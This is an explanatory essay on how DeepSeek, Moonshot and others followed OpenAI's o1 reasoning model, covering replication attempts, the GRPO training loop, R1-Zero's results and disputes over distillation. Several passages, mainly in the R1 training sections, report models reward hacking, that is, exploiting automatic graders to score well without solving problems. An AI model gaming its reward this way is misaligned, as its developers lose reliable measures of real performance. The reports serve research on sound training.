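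A group led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University began work on the day of the announcement. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) counted the words and lines in the eight published traces and found that harder problems had longer traces. Words such as "consider" and "possible" tended to mark places where the model weighed several approaches, and "wait" and "alternatively" marked places where it changed its approach. Two doctoral students in mathematics then mapped the structure of the mathematical reasoning.

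From this the group described the training text it needed and tried four ways of producing it. It ran a tree search with a grader for each step, let a model choose when to backtrack, had one model criticise another, and recorded how people solve problems, including their dead ends. By 8 October it had trained a model on 327 examples that included mistakes and corrections. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, this model did about 8% better than models trained on direct solutions.

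The result is some evidence for splicing as a method, though on a small scale and far from o1's performance, which the group said it was not trying to match. It was not strictly an independent replication, because the group had a clue from o1's traces and training material from GPT-4, another OpenAI model. Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-4 had rewritten parts of the training examples, and that the model's habit of reflecting on its work came from those parts.

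### Which guesses proved unnecessary

DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 later reached results comparable to o1's without tree search or step-by-step grading. For mathematics and code, rewarding correct final answers on a large scale was enough. This shows that a follower could do without the two techniques, though OpenAI may have used one or both.

Outsiders put a lot of work into tree search and into grading individual reasoning steps. Zeng and colleagues compared ten open projects that were trying to reproduce o1 or its style of reasoning. Five used some form of tree search, in training or in answering, and three of those also graded individual steps. Search was slow. In one project that their roadmap describes, training on a single standard set of mathematics problems took up to a week, most of it spent on search.

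Teams were slow to drop these ideas partly because nothing in OpenAI's documents contradicted them. The learned scoring function, the many candidate programs at the informatics contest and the plot of test-time compute all suggested that o1 selected among alternatives. The strongest contrary evidence was the remark that o1 was a single model, but Interconnects warned that this "may not tell the whole story". In the same post, Interconnects expected an open copy of o1 to be harder to make than a copy of ChatGPT, and supposed that OpenAI had paid skilled annotators to write out reasoning paths more than a year earlier. An open laboratory that believed this would have thought it needed a budget for annotators before starting.

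### What researchers had already published

On the day of the release, the programmer Simon Willison described o1 in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* as an extension of a familiar trick, asking a model to think step by step. He traced the trick to a May 2022 paper, which had shown that it improves language models' reasoning. The result was quick to reproduce, so by 2024 most developers knew that a written chain of thought helps.

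Training a model to write better chains was also an old idea. In 2022, more than two years before o1, Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, a method that matches the filtering hypothesis. A model writes out its reasoning for a set of questions, the researchers discard the attempts that end in a wrong answer, and the model trains on the rest. The cycle then repeats with the improved model.

Work on verifiers is older still. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had a model write many solutions to school mathematics problems and trained a second model to pick the best. Uesato and colleagues studied rewards for individual steps in 2022. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* appeared in May 2023, although later bibliographies often date it to its 2024 conference publication. For that paper, human annotators marked each step of a model's solutions. Many outsiders reasonably took the paper as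 evidence of what OpenAI was doing, which helps explain why so many expected o1 to use step-by-step grading.

In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek published a paper on mathematical reasoning that introduced GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm for language models that needs fewer computing resources than earlier methods. DeepSeek, which later produced the best-known answer to o1, was therefore already using reinforcement learning on mathematics.

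The most recent strand of research was on test-time compute, with two studies released in the weeks before o1. Brown and colleagues found that as a model makes more attempts, the share of problems it solves at least once keeps growing, and that this share approaches 100% even for small models on a standard mathematics set. Choosing the correct attempt remained difficult. Snell and colleagues found that extra computation when answering improved results, whether the model wrote several solutions in parallel or revised a single one, but that a larger model was a better use of the same budget for hard problems.

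All the ingredients were therefore public, but some of the published results were discouraging. One 2024 paper compared reinforcement learning with simple filtering on two sets of mathematics problems, and filtering consistently did better. Another argued that language models cannot correct their own mistakes without outside feedback, though o1 appeared to do this in its traces. A manager who read this literature in the summer of 2024 could have justified spending the money on something else.

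Above all, nobody outside OpenAI had shown that the approach kept improving with scale. Zeng and colleagues noted that studies of reinforcement learning on large language models had been small and could not be used to predict what a larger run would achieve. Apart from OpenAI's plot, they found little research on the question. Wang similarly observed that none of the various proposals for training models to reason had yet produced a significant breakthrough at scale.

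### The dispute over what the announcement gave away

AI researchers still argue online about what rivals learned on 12 September. Some hold that OpenAI gave away the principle even though it said little, because there are only so many ways to combine chains of thought, verifiers and learning algorithms, and even a few hints rule out most of them. Others who share this view think rivals learned more from using the model and studying how it behaved than from what OpenAI wrote.

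The anonymous *Here’s something that confuses me about o1/o3* takes the other side, arguing that the idea was obvious and within reach anyway. It describes the new models as ordinary language models trained with reinforcement learning to solve checkable problems, with no clever search while answering. It argues that anybody who had seen how well step-by-step prompting worked could have thought of this, and that people discussed the idea many times in 2022 and 2023. It asks why nobody had built such a model by early 2023.

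A reply in the same discussion offers a plausible answer. Simple ideas in machine learning can take weeks or months of failed runs before they work, and during that time a researcher can't tell a bad idea from a small programming error. The company in the model of belief is in the same position, since its confidence falls with each year of failure even if the method is sound. A researcher who learns that somebody else has succeeded has reason to keep looking for the error. The original poster suspected instead that the obvious approach needed some unknown trick. If so, the announcement did not reveal it, and followers had to find it.

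OpenAI's history suggests that knowing the idea was not enough to be confident that it would work. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), dated the first results that gave the company confidence in the method to mid-2023, though he was writing three years later. The OpenAI researcher Ilge Akkaya said in an interview with Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, that she had not believed in the approach from the beginning. If people inside the company had doubts before they saw the data, outsiders with the same published papers presumably had more.

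In November 2023, during the upheaval in OpenAI's leadership, the press also reported rumours of an internal project called Q* and a model that could solve certain mathematical problems given vast computing resources. Interconnects linked this report to o1. Competitors therefore had weak evidence that such a model was feasible for about ten months, along with most of the published research, and none of them released a comparable model in that time. Some participants in the online dispute infer that secrecy worked surprisingly well until the release. They suggest that other companies did not try very hard because they were unsure how good or important the results were.

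The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Base models improved during those ten months, so a method that failed on the models of late 2023 might have worked on those of late 2024 even without an announcement. A competitor may also have been close to finishing when o1 appeared. The same participants think OpenAI overestimated how close its rivals were. A company that expects to lose its lead anyway has little reason to delay a demonstration, so such a mistake could have led OpenAI to inform its competitors sooner than it needed to.

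### How much was signal and how much was clue

The announcement delivered the feasibility signal and the method clues on the same day, so separating them requires comparing its contents with earlier publications rather than comparing dates. The main clue, reinforcement learning on chains of thought, had been published in a simple form in 2022. The announcement was the first publication to report the size of the gain and its steady growth with computation, so most of the new information was feasibility signal.

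OpenAI's plots showed that large gains were possible and indicated where a lab trying to replicate o1 should use its computing power. Reinforcement learning was already a publicly known method, but by naming it, OpenAI drew attention to one of many lines of published work, which makes the disclosure an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense.

The clues revealed much less about the details. If the four hypotheses had been equally likely and a team had tested them one at a time, it would have needed two and a half tests on average. In practice, the order of the tests mattered more than the number of hypotheses. A team that began with filtering, the simplest, was close to what worked for R1, while a team that began with tree search could spend months on a method it did not need. The documents gave no reason to begin with the simplest method, and the emphasis on scoring and selection suggested starting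 with a more complex one.

The relative usefulness of the disclosures also varied between the groups trying to replicate o1. DeepSeek had published its own reinforcement learning method for mathematics in February, so it can have learned little from the words "reinforcement learning". The news that a large run would produce good results was probably far more useful to it. The Shanghai group had less prior work to build on and relied heavily on the eight traces, which gave it examples of a successful model's reasoning to imitate.

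## What the followers and OpenAI say happened

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI each announced a reasoning model within ten weeks of o1-preview. Both companies have described how they built their models, and people at OpenAI have given two explanations for DeepSeek's success that are hard to reconcile. All of these sources have something at stake, so the release dates are the most reliable evidence.

### The order of release

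| Model | Developer | Date | Months after o1-preview | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k0-math | Moonshot AI | 16 November 2024 | 2.1 | Test scores, with access promised within weeks |
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 2.3 | A free chat service that showed the reasoning |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | Late November 2024 | About 2.5 | Weights to download |
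| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 3.2 | An experimental version |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 | Weights, code and a report |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 | A report on the training |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 5.4 | A product on sale |

The table's dates for the two DeepSeek models come from DeepSeek's own news list. The date for k0-math comes from a company statement reported in Global Times' *Chinese AI start-up unveils latest reasoning model comparable to OpenAI o1 series* (2024). The dates for the Alibaba, Google and Anthropic models are the commonly cited release dates.

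The models in the table did not all reach the same standard. R1-Lite-Preview beat o1-preview on three of six tests and lost on the other three, according to *Reasoning Revealed*. It scored 52.5% on AIME, compared with 44.6% for o1-preview and the 74% OpenAI had reported for the full o1. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not claim to match the full o1 until January. A company could therefore say it had caught up after two months or four, depending on whether it meant o1-preview or the full o1.

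The followers also had different information. The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* notes that DeepSeek, unlike OpenAI, let users read R1-Lite-Preview's reasoning as the model wrote it. DeepSeek also published figures for how accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning, which OpenAI had left vague. The model's AIME accuracy rose from 21% with under 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 66.7% with over 100,000, a little under seven points for each doubling. Anyone who released a model after 20 November could have learned from DeepSeek as well as from OpenAI. By the time Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's report on R1 had been public for five weeks.

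DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview 69 days after o1-preview, which is very little time to decide to follow a competitor, collect problems, train a model and open it to the public. The company probably had a head start from its earlier reinforcement learning work on mathematics. R1-Lite-Preview ran on a smaller base model than DeepSeek's main one at the time. R1 was built on the much larger V3 and appeared 25 days after it, so DeepSeek had presumably worked out the method at small scale and then repeated it on V3.

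### Moonshot's account

Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's chief executive, was discussing several ingredients of a reasoning model around the beginning of 2024. In *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin*, he said 2025 and 2026 might be the years when most of a model's computation went into data the model had generated itself. He said such data was fairly easy to produce for limited problems such as mathematics and code, and that Moonshot had made some progress.

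But reasoning was not Moonshot's priority then. The company had staked its reputation on long context, the ability to take in very long documents. In February 2024, Yang told Tencent News that the next two milestones were a model that handled all media in a unified way and one that kept improving without human data. He expected them to take two or three years, possibly less, and thought reasoning would follow once they were reached. OpenAI announced o1 six and a half months later.

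Moonshot first gave its chatbot a mode that it said could "think and reflect", which Jiang, in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot AI updates Kimi chatbot*, likened to o1. k0-math followed in November. In Moonshot's own tests, it beat o1-preview and o1-mini on three sets of Chinese examination questions and a standard mathematics set, but on two harder sets it reached only 90% and 83% of o1-mini's best scores. KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid, but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder* also reported that Yang acknowledged the model's weaknesses. When asked for 1 + 1, it treated the question as a possible trap and tried the sum with apples and then with hours before confirming that the answer was 2. Moonshot released a model for reasoning about images in December and k1.5 in January, according to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi hard against the full-blooded version o1 of multimodal* (2025).

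Yang explained the change of direction at the k0-math launch. He thought pretraining could still improve, perhaps for one more generation of models, but that reinforcement learning would matter most from then on. He said nobody can write out the reasoning for every problem, but a model can learn a lot from a hundred annotated examples if it works through the rest by itself. His team had given k0-math few ready-made patterns of thought and wanted it to develop its own.

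This explanation does not include o1 as a reason. But Moonshot presented k0-math as a counterpart to o1 and compared it with the two public versions of o1, so o1 was at least the target. The timing suggests that o1 also changed the company's priorities, but Yang could have reached the same view from the problems with pretraining that the industry was discussing that autumn.

Yang was more direct about what a follower learns from a leader when he discussed Sora, a video generator that OpenAI showed in February 2024 and described in a technical report. He said Moonshot had already been working in a similar direction, so the direction did not greatly surprise him, but the timing did, because he had expected such results later. He assumed that OpenAI had left the most important points out of the report, but he still valued it because it told him things that Moonshot would otherwise have had to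 learn through experiments. He told the interviewer that the most important signal was that the approach could scale to some extent. He said Moonshot had to work out the missing details by judging Sora's results in light of its own earlier experiments.

Yang had no reason to shape these remarks to fit the later dispute about o1. By his account, Moonshot already believed in the goal, and learned from Sora how soon it could be reached and that it could skip certain experiments. But Sora's report gave more technical detail than the o1 announcement, so o1 probably saved Moonshot fewer experiments.

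The Kimi Team (2025) wrote in *Kimi k1.5* that earlier published work on scaling reinforcement learning with language models had not produced competitive results. Researchers have an incentive to call earlier work inadequate, because doing so makes their own look newer, but this claim agrees with what Zeng and colleagues had found when they surveyed the literature in December.

### DeepSeek's account and the referees

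DeepSeek's researchers have said that during training R1 developed strategies that people hadn't prescribed, such as checking its own work. They published a first version of their paper in January 2025, and Nature published a peer-reviewed version on 17 September. The supplementary material put the cost of training R1 at the equivalent of $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Training cost figures like these usually leave out failed experiments and salaries, so they don't show how much DeepSeek saved by coming second.

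During the review, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that, like most other developers, they had trained the base model on text from the web, so it would have taken in whatever AI-written text was already there.

By the strictest standard, this admission means that R1 was not an independent replication, because its training data included some outputs from OpenAI's models. But hardly any language model trained on recent web pages would meet that standard. The accidentally included text is also unlikely to have taught R1 to reason as o1 does, because only eight of o1's raw reasoning traces were public. Ordinary answers from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat service, would have been far more common on the web. They may have made the base model better at mathematics and at explaining its steps, which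 would have given the reinforcement learning a stronger starting point.

Some Chinese specialists had doubts about the base model. Dozens of AI researchers, investors and others in the industry met behind closed doors on 26 January 2025 to discuss R1. One participant doubted that a model pretrained on plain internet text could learn to reflect on its own work through reinforcement learning alone, because so little high-quality material is online. They thought the ability came from a final stage of pretraining on selected data. If so, the origin of that data matters, though the participant did not accuse DeepSeek of anything.

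Scientific American reported that DeepSeek denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models to build R1. That denial could be true even if the company deliberately used ordinary answers from those models when it built V3.

### OpenAI's two accounts

On 27 December 2024, the day after DeepSeek released V3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that it is relatively easy to copy something you know works and extremely hard to do something new without knowing whether it will work. He named no company. His remark comes close to describing the feasibility signal, since he attributes the follower's advantage to knowing that the thing works. But he didn't say whether "copy" meant working out a method again or training on someone else's outputs.

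A month later, Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, congratulated DeepSeek and wrote that it had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. He was commenting on DeepSeek's paper and was one of the few people who could compare it with OpenAI's own work, so his statement is the best available evidence that R1's method resembled o1's. It is weaker evidence of how DeepSeek developed the method, because he could see the paper but not the company's data or internal discussions.

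Within days of R1's release, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft also claimed that DeepSeek had trained the model partly on ChatGPT. OpenAI repeated the charge on 12 February 2026 in a memo to the House of Representatives committee on China. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington national security institute, summarised the memo in *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). According to the summary, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to get around its access restrictions, relied on unauthorised resellers and developed more sophisticated ways of distilling.

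These allegations mostly concern the year after R1, though the summary presents them as new evidence. A company that distilled a competitor's models in 2025 is somewhat more likely to have done so in 2024, but its later conduct cannot establish what went into a model it had already released. The summary also mentions some developers' claims that DeepSeek's updated R1 drew on Google's Gemini models. The same objection applies, because DeepSeek released that update on 28 May 2025, four months after the original.

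These statements could all be true. DeepSeek could have found the reinforcement learning method itself, as Chen said, without training on OpenAI's reasoning examples, as DeepSeek said, and still have trained its base model on ChatGPT's answers, which would make OpenAI's allegation correct too. Knowledge of the method and OpenAI's outputs would then both have helped, at different stages of training. The accounts would conflict directly only if OpenAI meant that R1 had learned to reason from o1's outputs. The American security agencies that accused DeepSeek in 2026 of using distillation to train R1 came closer to making that claim.

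### Who gains from each version, and what outsiders have checked

DeepSeek benefits if people believe it discovered its methods independently. Using OpenAI's outputs to build a competing model would break OpenAI's terms, and R1 was a source of national pride in China. One Chinese video game executive said it would shape the country's destiny. OpenAI has an interest in saying that DeepSeek relied on its outputs, because that makes a cheap rival look less impressive. It sent its memo to legislators who deal with competition from China and who were more likely to act on a theft than on a discovery.

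Altman's remark flatters pioneers, and his company wants to be seen as one. Chen's statement has more weight because it conceded something to a competitor when the industry was asking whether OpenAI had lost its lead. It also served OpenAI by reminding readers that the company had found the ideas first.

Scientific American interviewed two specialists about the denial. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall reviewed the paper for Nature and works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said he could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but that other laboratories' replication attempts suggested the recipe was probably good enough without them.

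Both judgments are limited because DeepSeek did not publish its training data with the paper. Readers had to judge the company's denial by whether the method it described was plausible and consistent with the results. Tunstall's argument shows that a company could have built something like R1 without OpenAI's reasoning examples, but not that DeepSeek did, because a developer can use a shortcut it doesn't need. Other teams' results with the published recipe are still much better evidence of what a follower needs than either company's account of itself, and anyone with enough hardware can check them.

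No comparable outside review supports Moonshot's account. The evidence comes from the company's own report, its internal tests and interviews with its chief executive, who was speaking to the press and at times to potential investors. But OpenAI's best-known accusations concerned DeepSeek, so Moonshot had less need to defend itself when it described k1.5.

### What other followers thought they were saving

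Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek*, translated a summary of the January meeting. The participants estimated that followers need about a tenth of the computation that pioneers do, because followers don't have to explore. They did not show how they arrived at this figure, and it does not separate the channels.

They said the path from o1 to R1 was unclear and difficult, but a follower could aim from the first day for a result that somebody else had proved possible, and could track intermediate markers on the way. A follower learns more from a published score than from the bare news of success. If a leader reports 74% on an exam and a follower's latest attempt scores 50%, the follower knows how far it has to go. It also knows that a plateau at 50% is a fault in its own work, or at least that a better result is possible.

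The same people gave an explanation for R1's quick development that has little to do with information. They thought catching up on reasoning models was easier than building a competitive language model from scratch, because reasoning models use nearly the same architecture as ordinary language models. One point in the summary describes the task as not particularly difficult. They otherwise praised DeepSeek warmly, so they were probably not trying to belittle it.

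### Why American rivals were not faster

Google and Anthropic had more money than DeepSeek or Moonshot and saw the same announcement. Google released its experimental model a month after DeepSeek's preview and a month before R1. Anthropic followed R1 by five weeks. Meta looks slower, though the evidence is hearsay. Participants at the January meeting had heard that it was still trying to reproduce DeepSeek's work.

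The participants suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI had not worked in DeepSeek's direction because the companies thought their computing power was better used elsewhere. DeepSeek worked only on language and dropped projects such as image understanding. The participants also thought that large companies had to keep a lower profile, could not release models too often, and might have been holding back better ones.

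All of this is guesswork by outsiders, but OpenAI's own history gives the last suggestion some support. By Pachocki's dating, the company was confident in its method more than a year before it announced o1. Another large company could similarly have had a working reasoning model for months before customers saw it. It might have been testing the model's safety, reducing the cost of serving it to millions of people or building it into an existing product. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could answer immediately or reason at length, so Anthropic had done more than add a separate reasoning model. DeepSeek, by contrast, could release a preview limited to 50 messages a day.

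The companies also had different incentives. DeepSeek, which Chinese AI circles had rarely mentioned before December 2024, had a great deal to gain from matching o1 in public. Anthropic already had a successful product and paying customers, so it had more to lose by diverting processors to a new kind of training.

Google's timing is also some evidence that training on o1's answers wasn't essential to following quickly. Google released a reasoning model just over three months after o1, and nobody has seriously accused it of distilling o1. But no outsider has audited Google's training data, and Google had been researching reinforcement learning for years, so a smaller company without o1's outputs might have needed longer.

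## Experiments that trained reasoning without a teacher model

A company doesn't need a rival's outputs if it can train its own base model to reason using only problems, known answers and a program that checks the model's answers. DeepSeek described such an experiment in January 2025. Other teams have since run their own versions, one for less than the price of a textbook and another on a model with a trillion weights. Their results are good evidence that the method works, but it is harder to tell whether the base models had learned from a rival's text before the experiments.

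### One training step

During training, the model writes several attempts at each problem, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. A checker then marks every attempt, by comparing the final answer with the known one in mathematics or by running test cases on a program. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. This repeats thousands of times with new problems. The model learns only from text it wrote itself, without being shown a good solution.

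DeepSeek used its own algorithm, GRPO, which scores each attempt with a number called the advantage:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose the model makes four attempts and one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation, which measures the spread, is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If three of the four were correct, each correct attempt would have an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. The algorithm therefore adjusts the model most strongly for attempts with the rarer result.

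If a model's attempts at a problem all succeed or all fail, none differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. The choice of base model therefore matters a lot. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail 16 times in a row about 85% of the time, compared with 7% for a model with a 15% chance. Reinforcement learning can strengthen an ability that the model shows occasionally, but gets almost no signal if the ability never appears.

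Two more terms keep the training stable. One limits how much credit the algorithm gives for making a successful attempt more likely in a single step, so a lucky guess doesn't change the model too much. The other is a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

An older algorithm, PPO, instead estimates the average by training a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict how much reward a half-finished attempt will earn. That prediction is difficult when the model may later reject its own reasoning. GRPO saves the memory and computation that this network needs, but the choice between them is probably not decisive. In DeepSeek's test on a model with 16 billion weights, PPO did much worse than GRPO at a common default setting and almost as well after tuning.

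### R1-Zero

R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek described in *Nature*, is the purest version of the experiment. Their preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which they later revised to match the *Nature* paper, includes the supplementary details. They began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They gave it no example solutions before starting reinforcement learning, an approach researchers now call zero RL.

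The prompt was a few fixed sentences describing an assistant that thinks about a question before answering it, with instructions to put the reasoning and the answer between separate markers. It included no advice on how to think. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and following the format. The team avoided trained graders because it had seen models learn to score well with them without solving the problems, which is known as reward hacking.

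In every training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. Its score on the 2024 AIME exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. Taking the majority answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. Its accuracy on the hardest level of a standard set of mathematics problems rose from about 55% to 90%.

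Comparing R1-Zero with its starting score of 15.6% overstates the method's benefit, because a base model is bad at answering questions of any kind. DeepSeek-V3, the chat model that the company built from the same base with ordinary post-training, scored 39.2%. R1-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning on checkable problems, scored roughly twice that, close to the 79.2% that OpenAI reported for the December 2024 version of o1.

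R1-Zero's reasoning traces also grew longer during training, reaching thousands of tokens. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000 and became frequent after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues presented the sudden increase as an "aha moment" that showed the model's self-evolution.

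Part of this has a more ordinary explanation. At step 8,200, the engineers doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. Before then, the model could not have earned a reward for a 50,000-token solution. Its use of "wait" also rose at about that time, so people had some influence on when the behaviour appeared, even though they did not write examples of it.

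The run used 512 Nvidia H800 processors for 198 hours. At a rental price of $2 per processor-hour, it cost about $202,000 of the $294,000 spent on training R1. Neither figure includes the preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on a model with about 30 billion weights before training the large one.

The Nature version differs from the January 2025 preprint in several ways. The preprint gave R1-Zero's AIME score as 71.0%, with the same 86.7% for majority voting. It did not state the cost or discuss AI-written text in the base model's training data. Scientific American reported that the team also toned down its human-like descriptions of the model after comments from referees.

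### What failed before it worked

DeepSeek first tried this training on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, which consistently failed to improve on the AIME. Their answers became repetitive as they grew longer. Gains appeared only after the team moved to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion weights.

The team also tried the two techniques that many outsiders had expected to find in o1. Grading individual steps was difficult because nobody could say exactly what counts as a step, and the model learned to exploit the mistakes of an automatic grader. Tree search did not scale because language has vastly more possible continuations than a board game. The model meant to guide the search was also hard to train. Since one of the strongest teams following o1 tried the same techniques without success, some of the effort that other teams wasted because of o1's ambiguous clues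 may have been unavoidable.

### Four stages from R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was a poor product because it often ignored instructions and wrote hard-to-read reasoning that mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek built R1 in four more stages, and comparing the intermediate models shows what each stage contributed. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions, and Codeforces is a site for programming contests.

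| Model | How DeepSeek made it | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on V3-Base | 77.9% | 46.6% | 1,444 |
| Dev1 | Trained V3-Base on a few thousand edited traces | 59.0% | 71.7% | 1,534 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on Dev1 | 74.0% | 72.0% | 1,687 |
| Dev3 | Trained V3-Base on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 1,746 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on Dev3 | 79.8% | 83.3% | 2,029 |

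For Dev1, the team had R1-Zero solve thousands of problems and kept the solutions that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. Training on this small set made the model write more readably but perform much worse at mathematics.

Reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss. During this stage, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which slightly reduced coding performance in a separate test but stopped the model from mixing languages. DeepSeek then used Dev2 to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, and trained a fresh copy of V3-Base on these and about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as translation and creative writing.

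The last stage added rewards from models trained to judge helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used these rewards for only the final 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because training with them for longer encouraged reward hacking.

These stages mainly made the model more useful. R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, and it did worse on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad. R1 did have a teacher model, but it was DeepSeek's own. The case that DeepSeek learned to train reasoning without a rival's help therefore rests on R1-Zero, which had no teacher.

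A resemblance between R1's reasoning traces and those of another company's model may come from DeepSeek's editing. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 writes "I" because DeepSeek thought users would find it more engaging. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that the model's vivid reasoning style mostly reflects its engineers' choices and is not a sign of human-like intelligence.

### How k1.5 differs

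Moonshot's k1.5 used much the same training loop. The Kimi Team also had the model make a group of attempts, compared each reward with the group's average, and didn't use a second network to predict rewards.

The main difference is that Moonshot trained k1.5 on a small set of long reasoning traces before reinforcement learning, while R1-Zero had no such step. The company said it had produced the traces through careful prompting and checked them for correctness. This makes k1.5 weaker evidence that a follower can do without a teacher model, since outsiders have to trust Moonshot about where the traces came from.

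Moonshot also scored attempts partly on length to keep the traces short. Among the correct attempts at a problem, the shortest gained half a point and the longest lost half a point. A wrong attempt could lose points for length but never gain them. DeepSeek used no length penalty and let the traces grow.

The two companies also chose problems differently. Moonshot left out multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by luck, whereas DeepSeek's training data included 22,000 of them in science subjects. Moonshot also asked the model to guess each answer without reasoning and removed the problems it got right within eight tries, since rewarding correct guesses does little to teach a model to reason. Moonshot included problems with images, but DeepSeek did not.

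k1.5 scored 77.5% on the AIME, close to R1's 79.8%. Two companies therefore reached similar results with different update rules, warm-ups and rewards. This suggests that the shared core, reinforcement learning on a large number of checkable problems with a strong base model, did most of the work.

### Cheaper repetitions

The first well-known replication, TinyZero, came within days of R1. Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small models from Alibaba's Qwen family on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, only guessed, but somewhat larger ones learned to try combinations, check them and revise. The team put the cost at less than $30. Countdown is much simpler than olympiad problems, so TinyZero shows that the training loop can produce self-checking cheaply, but not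 that it can produce o1's abilities.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to ten base models from several families, using about 8,000 problems for each, and found that the models developed in different ways. Open-Reasoner-Zero used PPO on Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion weights, and scored 48.1% on the AIME. DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, modified GRPO and scored 50% on the AIME with the same base model and about 17,000 mathematics problems. DeepSeek had scored 47.0% when it trained that base model with its own method for comparison with distillation.

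An open team could therefore match DeepSeek on equal terms within about two months of R1's release. These scores are well below R1's, and most of the gap probably comes from the size of the base model. They are slightly above o1-preview's 44.6% but well below the 63.6% that DeepSeek listed for o1-mini, though the evaluation conditions may differ.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) later made a more uniform comparison in *Inherited, Not Invented*. They tested released models on the same 500 mathematics problems before and after training, and counted how often each model wrote "wait".

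| Experiment | Base model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | 10.8% | 91.4% | 0, under 0.01 |
| *SimpleRL-Zoo* | Mistral Small 24B | 21.4% | 75.8% | 0, under 0.01 |
| Kou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.9% | 76.0% | under 0.01, 0 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B | 65.8% | 76.4% | 4.95, 6.62 |
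| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | Olmo 3 7B | 52.3% | 84.9% | 5.07, 12.68 |

The scores before training need the same caution as R1-Zero's. Qwen2.5-32B scored 10.8% with Open-Reasoner-Zero's prompt and 35.8% in another set-up in the same study, so much of the apparent gain came from learning to answer in the expected form. The gain from 35.8% to 91.4% would still be large.

The most ambitious replication is *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied zero RL to a model with a trillion weights. It reports that advanced problem-solving strategies emerged without examples. It also reports that simply scaling up the method produced traces that were hard to read, as DeepSeek had found.

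Some projects that call themselves replications don't show whether reasoning can be trained without a teacher, because they started from a model already trained on R1's traces. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, lists several well-known reinforcement learning projects that did this, including Skywork-OR1 and DeepScaleR.

### What the base models had already read

The main objection to all these experiments is that the base models may have already learned from another model before reinforcement learning started. Base models are trained on web text, which has included a growing amount of AI-written text since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Three kinds of text could matter: the test questions, ordinary answers written by a rival's model, and long reasoning traces like o1's.

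If a model has seen the test questions, its score overstates its ability. DeepSeek removed any training text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question or its solution, about six million texts in mathematics alone. The company acknowledges that this filter misses paraphrases. A better check is an exam written after training. On the AIME of February 2025, R1 solved 11.3 of 15 problems on average, or 75%, compared with 12 for o1 and 3.3 for DeepSeek-V3. R1's score on the 2024 exam was only about five percentage points higher, so memorised answers cannot explain much of its performance.

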